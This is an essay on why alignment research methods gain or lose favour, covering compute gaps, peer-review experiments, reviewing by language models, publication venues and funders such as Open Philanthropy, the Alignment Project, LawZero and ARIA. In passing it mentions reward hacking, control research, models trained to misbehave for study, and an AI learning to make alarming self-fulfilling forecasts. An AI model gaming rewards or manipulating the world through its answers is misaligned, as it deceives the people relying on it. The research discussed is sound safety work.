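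The gap in resources between companies and universities is easier to document. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. For the broader category of "notable" models, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* puts companies' share at nearly 90% in 2024, up from 60% the year before. According to Yazdanbakhsh, training the largest Llama 2 model took about 1.72 million hours of processor time, so a university department with 64 of the same processors would have needed about three years.

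Saphra and colleagues think such gaps in computing resources are temporary. After Google's success in 2005, large commercial systems dominated translation into English for several years. In 2013, an academic group with modest hardware beat them convincingly, helped by efficient software. BERT, a 2018 language model that many small laboratories considered out of reach, now runs on a laptop.

But this time, Saphra and colleagues note, the compute behind large language models has doubled in less than a year, while Moore's law doubles computing power about every two years. If the compute used for these models doubles every year and computing power every two, a laboratory with a fixed budget falls behind by a factor of eight in six years. It can still repeat old experiments, but perhaps not at the scale where the results would differ.

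The gap matters less for methods that start from a finished model. Elasky and colleagues could test debate on some of the strongest models of early 2026 with a grant and some donated credits because they only had to send the models questions. Stronger pretrained models likewise made reinforcement learning worth trying again, and not every laboratory had to train one. But researchers can't use a finished model to test how well a text GAN or a sentence VAE would do if trained from scratch on trillions of words.

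### Retesting with AI agents

AI systems that write code and run experiments could make it much cheaper to retry methods that have failed. With the numbers used earlier, a method has a 0.04 chance of working after two fair failures, so another attempt breaks even only if success is worth about 24 times the cost. If an agent did the work for a twentieth of the price, success would have to be worth only about 1.2 times the old cost. Many forgotten methods would meet that threshold.

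The agent mostly saves labour. If an experiment needs a long training run, the processors cost the same whoever writes the code, and the processor time Lambert reports for a single experiment in scaling up reinforcement learning is more than most universities can afford. The experiments also have to be good, and an agent might only reuse existing ideas, settle for its first attempt, or fail to pick out the findings that matter.

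A lack of originality wouldn't be much of a handicap in a retest, which uses an old idea by definition. In one small example, Elasky and colleagues checked their results with a standard statistic from medical testing after Michael questioned their choice of measure. Claude Fable had suggested the statistic, which was decades old and suited their needs.

Settling for the first attempt would be a more serious problem. Several methods recovered their reputations only after someone patiently adjusted them, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer did with reinforcement learning for translation and Li and colleagues did with their text VAE. In both cases, an agent that tried the obvious settings once would probably have confirmed the bad reputation.

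An agent might retest 100 dismissed methods, four of which actually work. As before, a method that doesn't work still appears to succeed 5% of the time. A careful test finds a working method 80% of the time, so it produces about 3.2 real successes and 4.8 false ones. A careless test finds a working method only 20% of the time, so it produces 0.8 real successes and the same 4.8 false ones, which means about six in seven of its apparent successes are false. About three of the four working methods are also recorded as having failed again, and a reader who takes these for independent failures will be even less inclined to try them.

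People would then have to repeat the promising results, which is practical for eight methods but not for a hundred. Agents could also do the tuning if their developers told them to try many settings and report all of them, much as Caccia and colleagues did with their text GAN. Judging is the slow part of debate. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 sessions with human judges, and an agent can't speed that up unless a model replaces the person whose judgement is being studied.

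## What experiments on peer review show about reviewers' prior beliefs

Anyone who retests a dismissed method and gets a good result still has to convince reviewers, who may already know the method's reputation. If they mark the paper down for that reason, the reputation can outlast the evidence for it. Low expectations are sometimes justified, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers give them too much weight. Several experiments offer evidence on this, though nearly all used work outside alignment.

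### How a machine-learning conference reviews a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review full papers and carry as much prestige as journals. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors submit papers anonymously. In 2021 almost every paper had at least three reviewers. Each scored the paper from 1 to 10, where 6 meant slightly above the acceptance threshold, and commented on its originality, quality, clarity and significance. The authors had a week to reply, and the reviewers then discussed the paper. An area chair recommended a decision, and more senior chairs compared it with decisions on other papers. The process took four months, and the conference accepted 25.6% of 9,122 submissions.

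Researchers can send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it usually gets new reviewers. Conferences have had to find many reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, another leading conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and that ICML now requires qualified authors to review.

This process does not require reviewers to set aside their opinion of a method family. A reviewer who thinks energy-based models are a dead end can, in good faith, give a paper about them a low mark for significance.

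### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees. The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

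| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second run of either conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 chairs later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

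Cortes and Lawrence also split each score into three parts: the quality on which reviewers of the paper agreed (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general generosity (0.24) and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. Scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best ones.

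These experiments can't reveal a prejudice that most reviewers share. Disagreement about reinforcement learning shows up as noise, but if nearly all reviewers distrust it, both committees reject a paper that uses it and the result looks like consistency. Cortes and Lawrence defend some inconsistency because it may stop reviewers from discriminating against the same type of paper every time.

### Three acceptances in a row

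A method family seldom recovers on the strength of one paper. Suppose it needs three, one to show that the method works, one to make it practical and one to try it at scale. Suppose also that each has the same chance as an average accepted paper from 2021, which was 49.4% with a fresh committee. The chance that all three get in at the first attempt is

0.494³ ≈ 0.12.

So even with no prejudice at all, a good line of work will usually meet at least one rejection.

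Resubmission helps a lot. If authors can submit each of three papers up to three times, and every attempt has the same independent chance, each paper gets in with probability 1 − 0.506³ ≈ 0.87 and all three with probability 0.66. These figures are optimistic because papers differ and a rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak. A typical rejected paper had only a 14.9% chance with the other committee, so two more attempts would succeed at most 1 − 0.851² ≈ 28% of the time unless the authors improved the paper. Authors often improve their papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared in other good venues.

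Noise in peer review also hurts a method family more when few groups work on it. If ten groups each try to publish three such papers about a fashionable method, the chance that at least one group succeeds without a rejection is about 72%. If only one group works on a neglected method, the chance is 12%. A rejection may delay that group by half a year, and if its doctoral student then moves to another topic, nobody is left to resubmit the paper.

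### Telling reviewers about an earlier rejection

The experiment in *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) is the closest analogue to an inherited reputation. The researchers recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, by offering those who reviewed well a place among the ICML 2020 reviewers. Each participant reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. All the papers had a short checklist on the first page, and for a randomly chosen half of the participants, it listed the paper's rejection from NeurIPS the year before. The participants didn't know that this was part of an experiment.

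Of the 133 reviewers whose reviews counted, those who saw the rejection notice scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they scored them 0.46 lower for quality, 0.44 lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for significance. The drop of 0.21 for originality wasn't statistically significant. They were no less confident in their scores. If a bad reputation has a similar effect, it may appear in reviews as complaints about sloppy work and unclear writing, which authors would find hard to tell from ordinary criticism.

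The variances from 2014 allow a rough estimate of how a 0.78-point penalty could affect acceptance. With three reviewers, the personal part of the average score has a standard deviation of √(1.27/3) ≈ 0.65. A paper whose agreed quality is exactly at the threshold is accepted half the time. If one reviewer takes off 0.78 points, the average falls by 0.26 and the paper's chance falls to about 34%. If all three do, it falls to about 12%. For three such papers, the chance that all are accepted drops from 12.5% to 4% with one biased reviewer per paper, and to less than 0.2% with three. This calculation leaves out the discussion between reviewers, which could correct the bias or spread it.

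The participants were novices, and only 48 of the 133 had reviewed before. Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying the result to senior reviewers, who may trust their own judgement more. But novices matter, because about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior volunteers. The participants weren't careless either. ICML took on 52 of them, and area chairs rated their reviews slightly above the conference average.

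A bigger problem for the analogy is that the notice concerned one paper, not a family of methods. Participants had also told the organisers which papers they wanted to review, and all but one of the 187 who received a paper got one they were willing or eager to read. Reviewers who strongly dislike a method family probably don't volunteer for papers about it, so this kind of matching may keep those papers away from the method's harshest critics.

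It may have been reasonable for the participants to take the rejection into account. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected was much less likely to be accepted by the other than a paper the first had accepted. But reviewers are supposed to give independent opinions. If they defer to last year's verdict, a second rejection is not independent evidence against the paper.

Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a 1977 experiment that dealt directly with reviewers' beliefs. Michael Mahoney gave reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. Those who received results contradicting their theoretical perspective were significantly harsher. A specialist who has long argued that reinforcement learning doesn't work on text is in much the same position when reviewing a paper that shows it does.

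### Expertise and novelty in grant review

Grant reviewers judge ideas before there are any results, so their prior beliefs can influence their judgments more. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 senior researchers, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading or who else was scoring them.

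Boudreau and colleagues found that experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. They measured closeness by comparing the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. Scores were about one point higher for the most distant pairs than for the closest, and because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals, this is a causal effect. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults. They found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests, since seniority made no difference and the nearest rivals received no special penalty.

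This result could favour a neglected method family. Papers on a popular method go to specialists who know its weaknesses, but a family that few people work on has few specialists, so generalists review more of its papers. If machine-learning reviewers behave like these medical researchers, the generalists would be kinder, though they might know the family only by its reputation.

High novelty, by contrast, lowered scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that going from the least to the most novel proposals lowered the score by 2.67 points. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised scores.

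That figure needs more caution than the one for expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. It comes from 689 of the scores and depends on statistical controls for topic, the author's record and the proposal's format. Without controls, the penalty is only 0.25 points and could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that an overlooked factor probably doesn't explain the penalty, because adding controls generally made it larger. But they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

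A revived method also isn't novel in the ordinary sense. REINFORCE was more than thirty years old when researchers returned to it for language models. An old method applied to a new problem could still count as highly novel if novelty is measured by keyword pairs. It would then face both reviewers who find the combination strange and reviewers who remember that the method failed.

### How long recognition takes

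*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) examines what happens to papers after publication. The study used the research articles published in 2001 in Web of Science, a large index covering all disciplines, and classed a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Combinations of less closely related journals counted as more novel.

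Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field, according to Social Science Space, and their citation counts varied more. But recognition came late. Moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be top-cited only when the researchers counted citations over at least nine years, as LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) explains. The extra citations came from other fields, and novel papers did no better than the rest in their home field.

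Highly novel papers appeared in journals whose Impact Factor (a measure of average citations) was 18% lower than that of the journals that published comparable papers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the leading journals make it harder for novel papers to get published. They may be right, but we can't tell from published papers where else they were submitted, and some authors may have chosen lower-impact journals from the start.

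The delay matters for a method family whose reputation depends on early results. If a novel paper needs nine years to show its influence, a funder who judges it after three will probably conclude that it failed. The home-field result also fits the history of reinforcement learning for text, which succeeded as RLHF while translation researchers were still lukewarm about it.

### What enters a field after a star dies

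A researcher who expects a hostile reception may never write the paper, and experiments on submitted work can't detect this. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied it indirectly in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and 3,076 small subfields in which those scientists had worked. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

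After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central topics but drew on different literature. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited ones hardly changed.

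In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the main federal funding panels and only three had edited journals, so few could have used those positions to block rivals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, which supports this explanation, though the researchers treat that comparison as a correlation. They also found signs that a star's surviving collaborators could keep newcomers out when they controlled funding or journals.

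If the same thing happens in machine learning, a method family's reputation could do most of its harm before any reviewer sees a paper. But Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. The life sciences consist largely of small, fairly separate communities, while machine-learning researchers change topics often and submit to the same few conferences.

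### Reviews written with language models

Many reviewers now use language models, whether or not the rules allow it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another major conference, were written entirely by models. If models favour familiar methods, their use in reviewing could entrench existing reputations.

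In the largest experiment so far, banning reviewers from using language models had almost no effect on decisions. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from a policy that allowed reviewers limited help from language models to one that banned it. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively.

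But the experiment tested the policy, which many reviewers ignored. In its second part, which randomised reviewers, Pangram's software classed 48% of reviews under the ban as written by people, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. That difference of 13 percentage points is too small to reveal much about how the models themselves affect scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier finding that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. If 13% of reviews changed by that much, the average would move by about 0.02 points, well within the trial's margin of error. The average could also stay the same if scores rose for familiar methods and fell equally for unfamiliar ones, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare types of method.

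*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of bias by subject. The study had three recent language models review papers submitted to ICLR. It matched papers that exposed risks or limitations, such as fairness audits and studies of jailbreaks, with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. The models scored the papers about risks or limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower out of 10. Revising the papers over several rounds in response to the models' comments didn't reliably help. Much safety research shows how systems fail, so this bias could affect it directly. However, the study was a simulation, and the bias concerns a paper's purpose more than the method family behind it.

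The same models preferred papers written by a language model to human papers on the same topics. The results in the machine-written papers were predictions, because nobody had run the experiments. On the 15 pairs where the models favoured the machine-written paper most strongly, human judges chose the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written paper 33%. A reviewer this easily impressed by presentation might rate a well-written paper highly even if its method is unfashionable. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* also cites work in which models handled novelty poorly, but that could mean either overrating or underrating new ideas. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes audits in which models favoured authors from prestigious institutions, so models respond to at least one kind of reputation.

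Any biases models have are likely to be more uniform than people's. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI conference in which a single system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones on criteria including technical accuracy. But an unpopular method can survive human review partly because researchers can resubmit a rejected paper to another committee, which may like it. Resubmitting would help much less if one system influenced every decision and had learned a bias against a method family from older papers.

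### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether reviewers mark down a paper because of its method family, in alignment or elsewhere in machine learning. Stelmakh and colleagues' survey of reviewer biases covers fame, gender, institution and positive results, but not method families. Somebody may have run such a test without attracting much notice. For now, the claim that reviewers hold back alignment techniques related to unpopular methods rests on analogy and anecdote.

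The experiment would be fairly easy to design, because one method can often be described truthfully in two ways. KL-penalised training, for example, is both reinforcement learning and a way of fitting an energy-based model. Researchers could write two versions of an alignment paper with the same equations, data and results, each using the terms of one family, and randomly assign reviewers to them. A difference in scores between the versions couldn't come from the quality of the results. Using several pairs of papers, edited by people who work on each family of methods, would reduce the risk that one version was better written.

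Assuming the 2014 variances, a study would need roughly 310 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Stelmakh and colleagues'. ICML collected more than 90,000 reviews in 2026.

A difference in scores could be reasonable, since one family's published results might be less reliable. To check, the researchers could ask each reviewer how likely the main result was to hold up, then have an independent team repeat the experiments. If results from the unpopular family held up more often than reviewers predicted, while predictions for the other family were about right, reviewers would be giving the bad reputation too much weight.

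## Publication venues, employers and funders

Reviewers can hold back a method family only when its researchers submit papers. A lot of alignment research is published without review, in forum posts, company blog posts and system cards (documents in which a company reports its safety tests of a new model). Employers and funders influence the choice of method even earlier, because they decide which projects get staff and computers.

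### Where alignment research appears

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers ten conferences and finds that those on machine learning and language processing host most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts the safety papers at three of the ten, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS. The table gives some of the 17 categories.

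| Kind of safety research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacks on models) | 584 | 25% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave, for study) | 5 | 0.2% |

Each paper got only one label, so some experiments on deliberately misaligned models are probably in another row. The count also leaves out work that researchers never submitted or reviewers rejected.

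Much alignment research appears on the Alignment Forum, a moderated site linked to LessWrong, or on arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. This three-to-one ratio overstates the forum's share, because their list missed many recent arXiv papers. When they trained a classifier to find the missing papers, they found that the number of arXiv papers was growing as fast as the number of forum posts. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

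The founders of the new Alignment Journal have criticised each existing type of outlet, though they have an interest in finding a gap for their journal to fill. They think machine-learning conferences favour short-term capability gains over understanding and rely on rushed reviewers. Workshops take good early work but filter it poorly, and a workshop paper does little for a career. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Forums are extremely fast, but only the most popular posts get a deep expert reading.

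Company blogs and system cards favor work relevant to a model the company is about to release. For instance, Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared in that model's system card. The researchers could use the model's internals before anyone outside the company had access to it, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the weights.

### A conference track and a journal

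AAAI, a large general AI conference, had special tracks on alignment in 2025 and 2026. The first topic listed in the 2026 *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, which Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces, was value alignment and reward modelling, so work descended from RLHF clearly fit the track.

The Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. Its founders intend to pay reviewers, and one proposed scale offers $500 for a standard review of a 20-page paper, plus $100 for each week it arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, so that readers learn more than that it was accepted. The journal's advisers include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the debate method together.

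Alignment Journal's standards favour theory. A paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, as well as papers on training techniques supported mainly by a good score. By that standard, they would probably have rejected the first papers on RLHF for text. The journal also acknowledges that its editors' expertise influences its choice of topics.

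### Publishing a failure

Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its disappointing 2025 results on SAEs to the Alignment Forum, as a set of snippets that it hadn't considered a good fit for a paper.

In a 2024 post, Google DeepMind reported an attempt to reproduce "ghost grads", a trick that Anthropic had proposed that January for reviving sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that never activate. The trick did worse than an older remedy until the team modified it. The team also ran into various difficulties when it trained SAEs on small artificial networks, where it hoped the right answers would be easier to know. It asked readers to treat the results like an idea from a colleague at a lab meeting. Few people would spend months turning such results into a paper, even though knowing about them can save another team weeks of work.

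The 2025 post got plenty of scrutiny, quite possibly more than three conference reviewers would have given it. Marks, who works for a competitor, challenged it in detail and the team replied. A moderator then featured the post, partly because it reported negative results. But the team was famous and was criticising a technique it had helped to make popular, so a student who posts a failed replication can't expect the same attention.

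The other drawback of relying on peer-reviewed work is its limited coverage. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed work and acknowledges that this leaves out arXiv and the forums. The count of conference papers has the same gap. Anyone who used such sources to judge SAEs would find the favourable conference papers but miss the DeepMind post.

This can badly distort a method's reputation. Suppose ten teams test a method, three succeed and seven fail. As before, a working method passes a test with probability 0.8, a useless one passes with probability 0.05, and the reader starts at 0.5. With all ten results, the odds that the method works are

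(0.8³ × 0.2⁷) / (0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 0.075,

which is a probability of about 0.07. A reader who sees only the three successes, and doesn't suspect that there were failures, calculates odds of 16³, or 4,096 to 1.

Conferences do publish negative results, however. ICLR published critiques of three well-known methods: reinforcement learning for translation (Choshen and colleagues), text GANs (Caccia and colleagues) and influence functions (Basu and colleagues). Each paper offered some explanation of why the method failed. Kantamneni and colleagues turned their similar findings on SAE probes into a full paper. No venue had rejected the DeepMind post, so part of the shortage of published failures comes from researchers' own judgement about what is worth writing up.

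The Alignment Journal asks for more negative results, including impossibility proofs, refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. This would help theorists who now post their failed attempts on a forum or don't share them at all. It would help the DeepMind team less, since their evidence came from particular SAEs on one model, unless they could use it to support a general claim.

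### The pull of benchmarks

A good benchmark result gives a hurried reviewer a reason to accept a paper. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained that researchers often failed to identify where their improvements came from. Papers would credit a complicated new design for gains that came from tuning. They cited a study in which properly tuned ordinary LSTMs beat several newer kinds of language model. They argued from examples and didn't measure how common the problem was.

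Tuning a new method more than an old one can make it look better even if the two are equally good. Suppose both methods have the same average score, and their scores vary by chance between configurations with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 50 configurations will be about 1.1 points above the average, and the best of five about 0.6. A researcher who tries 50 configurations of the new method and five of the old one can therefore expect to report a gain of about half a point. That is more than the improvement Choshen and colleagues got from reinforcement learning on translation.

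For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues labelled 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, sentence by sentence, for 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers. Only 15% connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Highly cited papers aren't typical, and researchers may have reasons for their work that they don't publish, but authors who want citations will imitate these papers.

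Unfashionable methods are at a disadvantage on standard tests because their rivals have had years of tuning on them. A safety method may have no standard test, and then researchers tend to adopt whatever they can measure, as they did with the reconstruction error of SAEs. Still, comparisons with simple baselines exposed the weaknesses of both text GANs and SAEs. Better benchmarks can often fix the problems of bad ones, and funders have asked for them. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted benchmarks for interpretability, and UK AISI, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, asked for ways to measure oversight on tasks that people can't easily judge. Researchers who built such tests with this funding would have to publish them somewhere other than the Alignment Journal.

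### How employers choose

Companies influence many more safety papers than they lead. In the conference count, Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had staff on 107. OpenAI had staff on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers often advise outsiders, and 48 papers came mainly from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. A mentor's preferred method can therefore spread to people outside the mentor's own organisation.

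A company has an extra reason to back a method that also improves its products. RLHF made models that customers preferred, so companies paid for labellers, software and experiments at full scale. Researchers who want the same resources for debate have to make the case on safety alone. But companies also spent heavily on SAEs, which had little obvious commercial use, and interpretability is the largest category at the conferences.

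Planning horizons are short, sometimes deliberately. Nanda has said that his DeepMind team starts with problems it believes are on the critical path to safe advanced AI, then narrows these to ones where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and then to ones it can study on today's models. Researchers can follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to something they can validate on an objective task. If it hasn't, they try another approach or problem.

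A rule like that would have saved much of the effort spent on SAE reconstruction scores. It would also disadvantage methods that need a long period of adjustment. Text VAEs took four years of work to reach gains that hardly mattered, while reinforcement learning for text had much better results after a similar period. A two-week check could hardly have shown which of the two would succeed.

### Two calls for proposals

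Safety papers at the three conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy about twelve times as often as the next most common philanthropic funder, but only 120 papers do so. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth has come from researchers whom these funders don't support directly, so the funders' preferences matter most for people who depend on them, such as independent researchers and small nonprofits.

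In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for funding three others. That July, AISI and its partners launched The Alignment Project with over £15 million. They said they had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. The table compares the two programmes.

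| Method or topic | Open Philanthropy | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Favoured, as a protocol to stress-test | Prominent, with many detailed questions |
| Reinforcement learning | Mainly as a source of reward hacking | An area of its own, including guarantees against reward hacking |
| Interpretability | Several areas, including probes for monitoring and alternatives to SAEs | One area |
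| Bayesian latent-variable models | Not listed | Invited, with open problems |
| Estimating the chance of very rare failures | Favoured | Invited |
| Formal logic for checking reasoning | Not listed | Invited |
| New, more transparent architectures | High bar | Scientist AI, described below, invited by name |

Influence functions and energy-based models are also missing from Open Philanthropy's 21 areas. However, the Alignment Project did invite work on generative flow networks, a close relative of energy-based models, in UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*. Hu and colleagues used these networks to sample chains of thought. The target distribution of a generative flow network is that of an energy-based model whose energy is minus the logarithm of the reward. AISI's open problems include an old difficulty with energy-based models. The target distribution is hard to sample from, so it is hard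 to tell how close a trained network has come to it.

Both funders accepted proposals outside their lists, although Open Philanthropy gave priority to those within. Both also admitted that familiarity had influenced them. Open Philanthropy called its list "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and AISI gave more detail on subjects where its own staff or collaborators worked. This is probably an important way for reputation to affect funding, even without prejudice. If few people work on a method, few become evaluators, and fewer calls for proposals include it. Adding the method to a list isn't enough, because evaluators who don't know it can't easily tell a good proposal from a bad one.

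UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The winners included economists working on incentive design and physicists testing a way of training networks that follows a known probability distribution. AISI promised another round for the summer of 2026, but later announced in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. An economist or physicist with one grant and no promise of a second has good reason to keep working partly in their original field.

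### LawZero

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It treats explanations of the data as latent variables written in ordinary language, so that a person can get the system's estimate of whether a statement is true rather than its prediction of what a human would say. LawZero would not train the system on people's approval, which it regards as a source of hidden goals.

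In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case for the design. According to the safety case, training teaches the system to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training also never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. If a published forecast of a bank run can cause one, a system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to make alarming forecasts, and this rule is meant to remove that incentive. LawZero argues that serious harm would then require many separate answers to be dishonest in a coordinated way, which training would penalise as inaccuracy, and that this is extremely unlikely under stated conditions.

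The conditions matter a great deal, and LawZero has so far only proposed experiments to test them. The safety case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of an agent that someone builds on top. Later that month NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. LawZero has produced theory, but no evidence yet that the system can compete with ordinary language models.

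LawZero is also an unusual example of an unpopular idea finding support. Bengio helped create deep learning, and his reputation probably makes up for much of the reputation the method lacks. A less famous researcher with the same proposal might not have got as much support.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. As first designed, it had three parts: building tools for writing formal models and checking proofs, developing specialised machine learning to use those tools, and applying both to systems such as supply chains. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for the main phase of the machine-learning part, which a single team was to lead.

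ARIA cancelled that phase in the autumn of 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the specialised team was supposed to develop. He also thought he would probably have chosen no winner anyway. ARIA later dropped the next round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity.

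Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is still building its open-source toolkit, which is now meant for large groups of AI agents to use. One early team, working on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that a guarantee can make a powerful AI system safe.

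Sutton's bitter lesson fits the cancelled part well, since general models overtook a specialised one before anyone had built it. It doesn't fit the tools, because better general models have made formal verification, a neglected approach, more attractive. Formal verification had always needed a lot of expert labour, and AI agents that can write proofs make it more practical. Dalrymple also points out that a proof checker is harder to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

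### The case for concentration

Some people who fund or lead safety research think there isn't time to try everything. Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as one reason for moving to cybersecurity, where feedback comes quickly. Nanda argues that researchers easily fool themselves, so they should prefer work they can check on existing models. A small field also gains from shared tools and from having enough people to review one another's results.

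Adding time to Kitcher's model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a popular method needs two years to produce results, and there is a 90% chance of having that long before advanced AI makes the work too late to matter. One more team raises the method's chance of success by one percentage point if there is enough time, so it adds 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the overall chance of success. A neglected method needs eight years, and its first team would give it a 5% chance of success in that time. If q is the probability of having eight years, that team adds 0.05q. The neglected method is the better choice when q is above 0.18. Someone who expects to have only three or four years should therefore choose the popular method, but even a one-in-four chance of having eight years is enough to favor the neglected one.

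The same funder can reasonably support alignment methods for less capable AI and for superintelligence. Open Philanthropy wanted methods for the near-human systems it expected soon, but it warned that most of these methods would probably fail once AI could outsmart its overseers. Its call therefore also included new approaches to superintelligence, though with a high bar.

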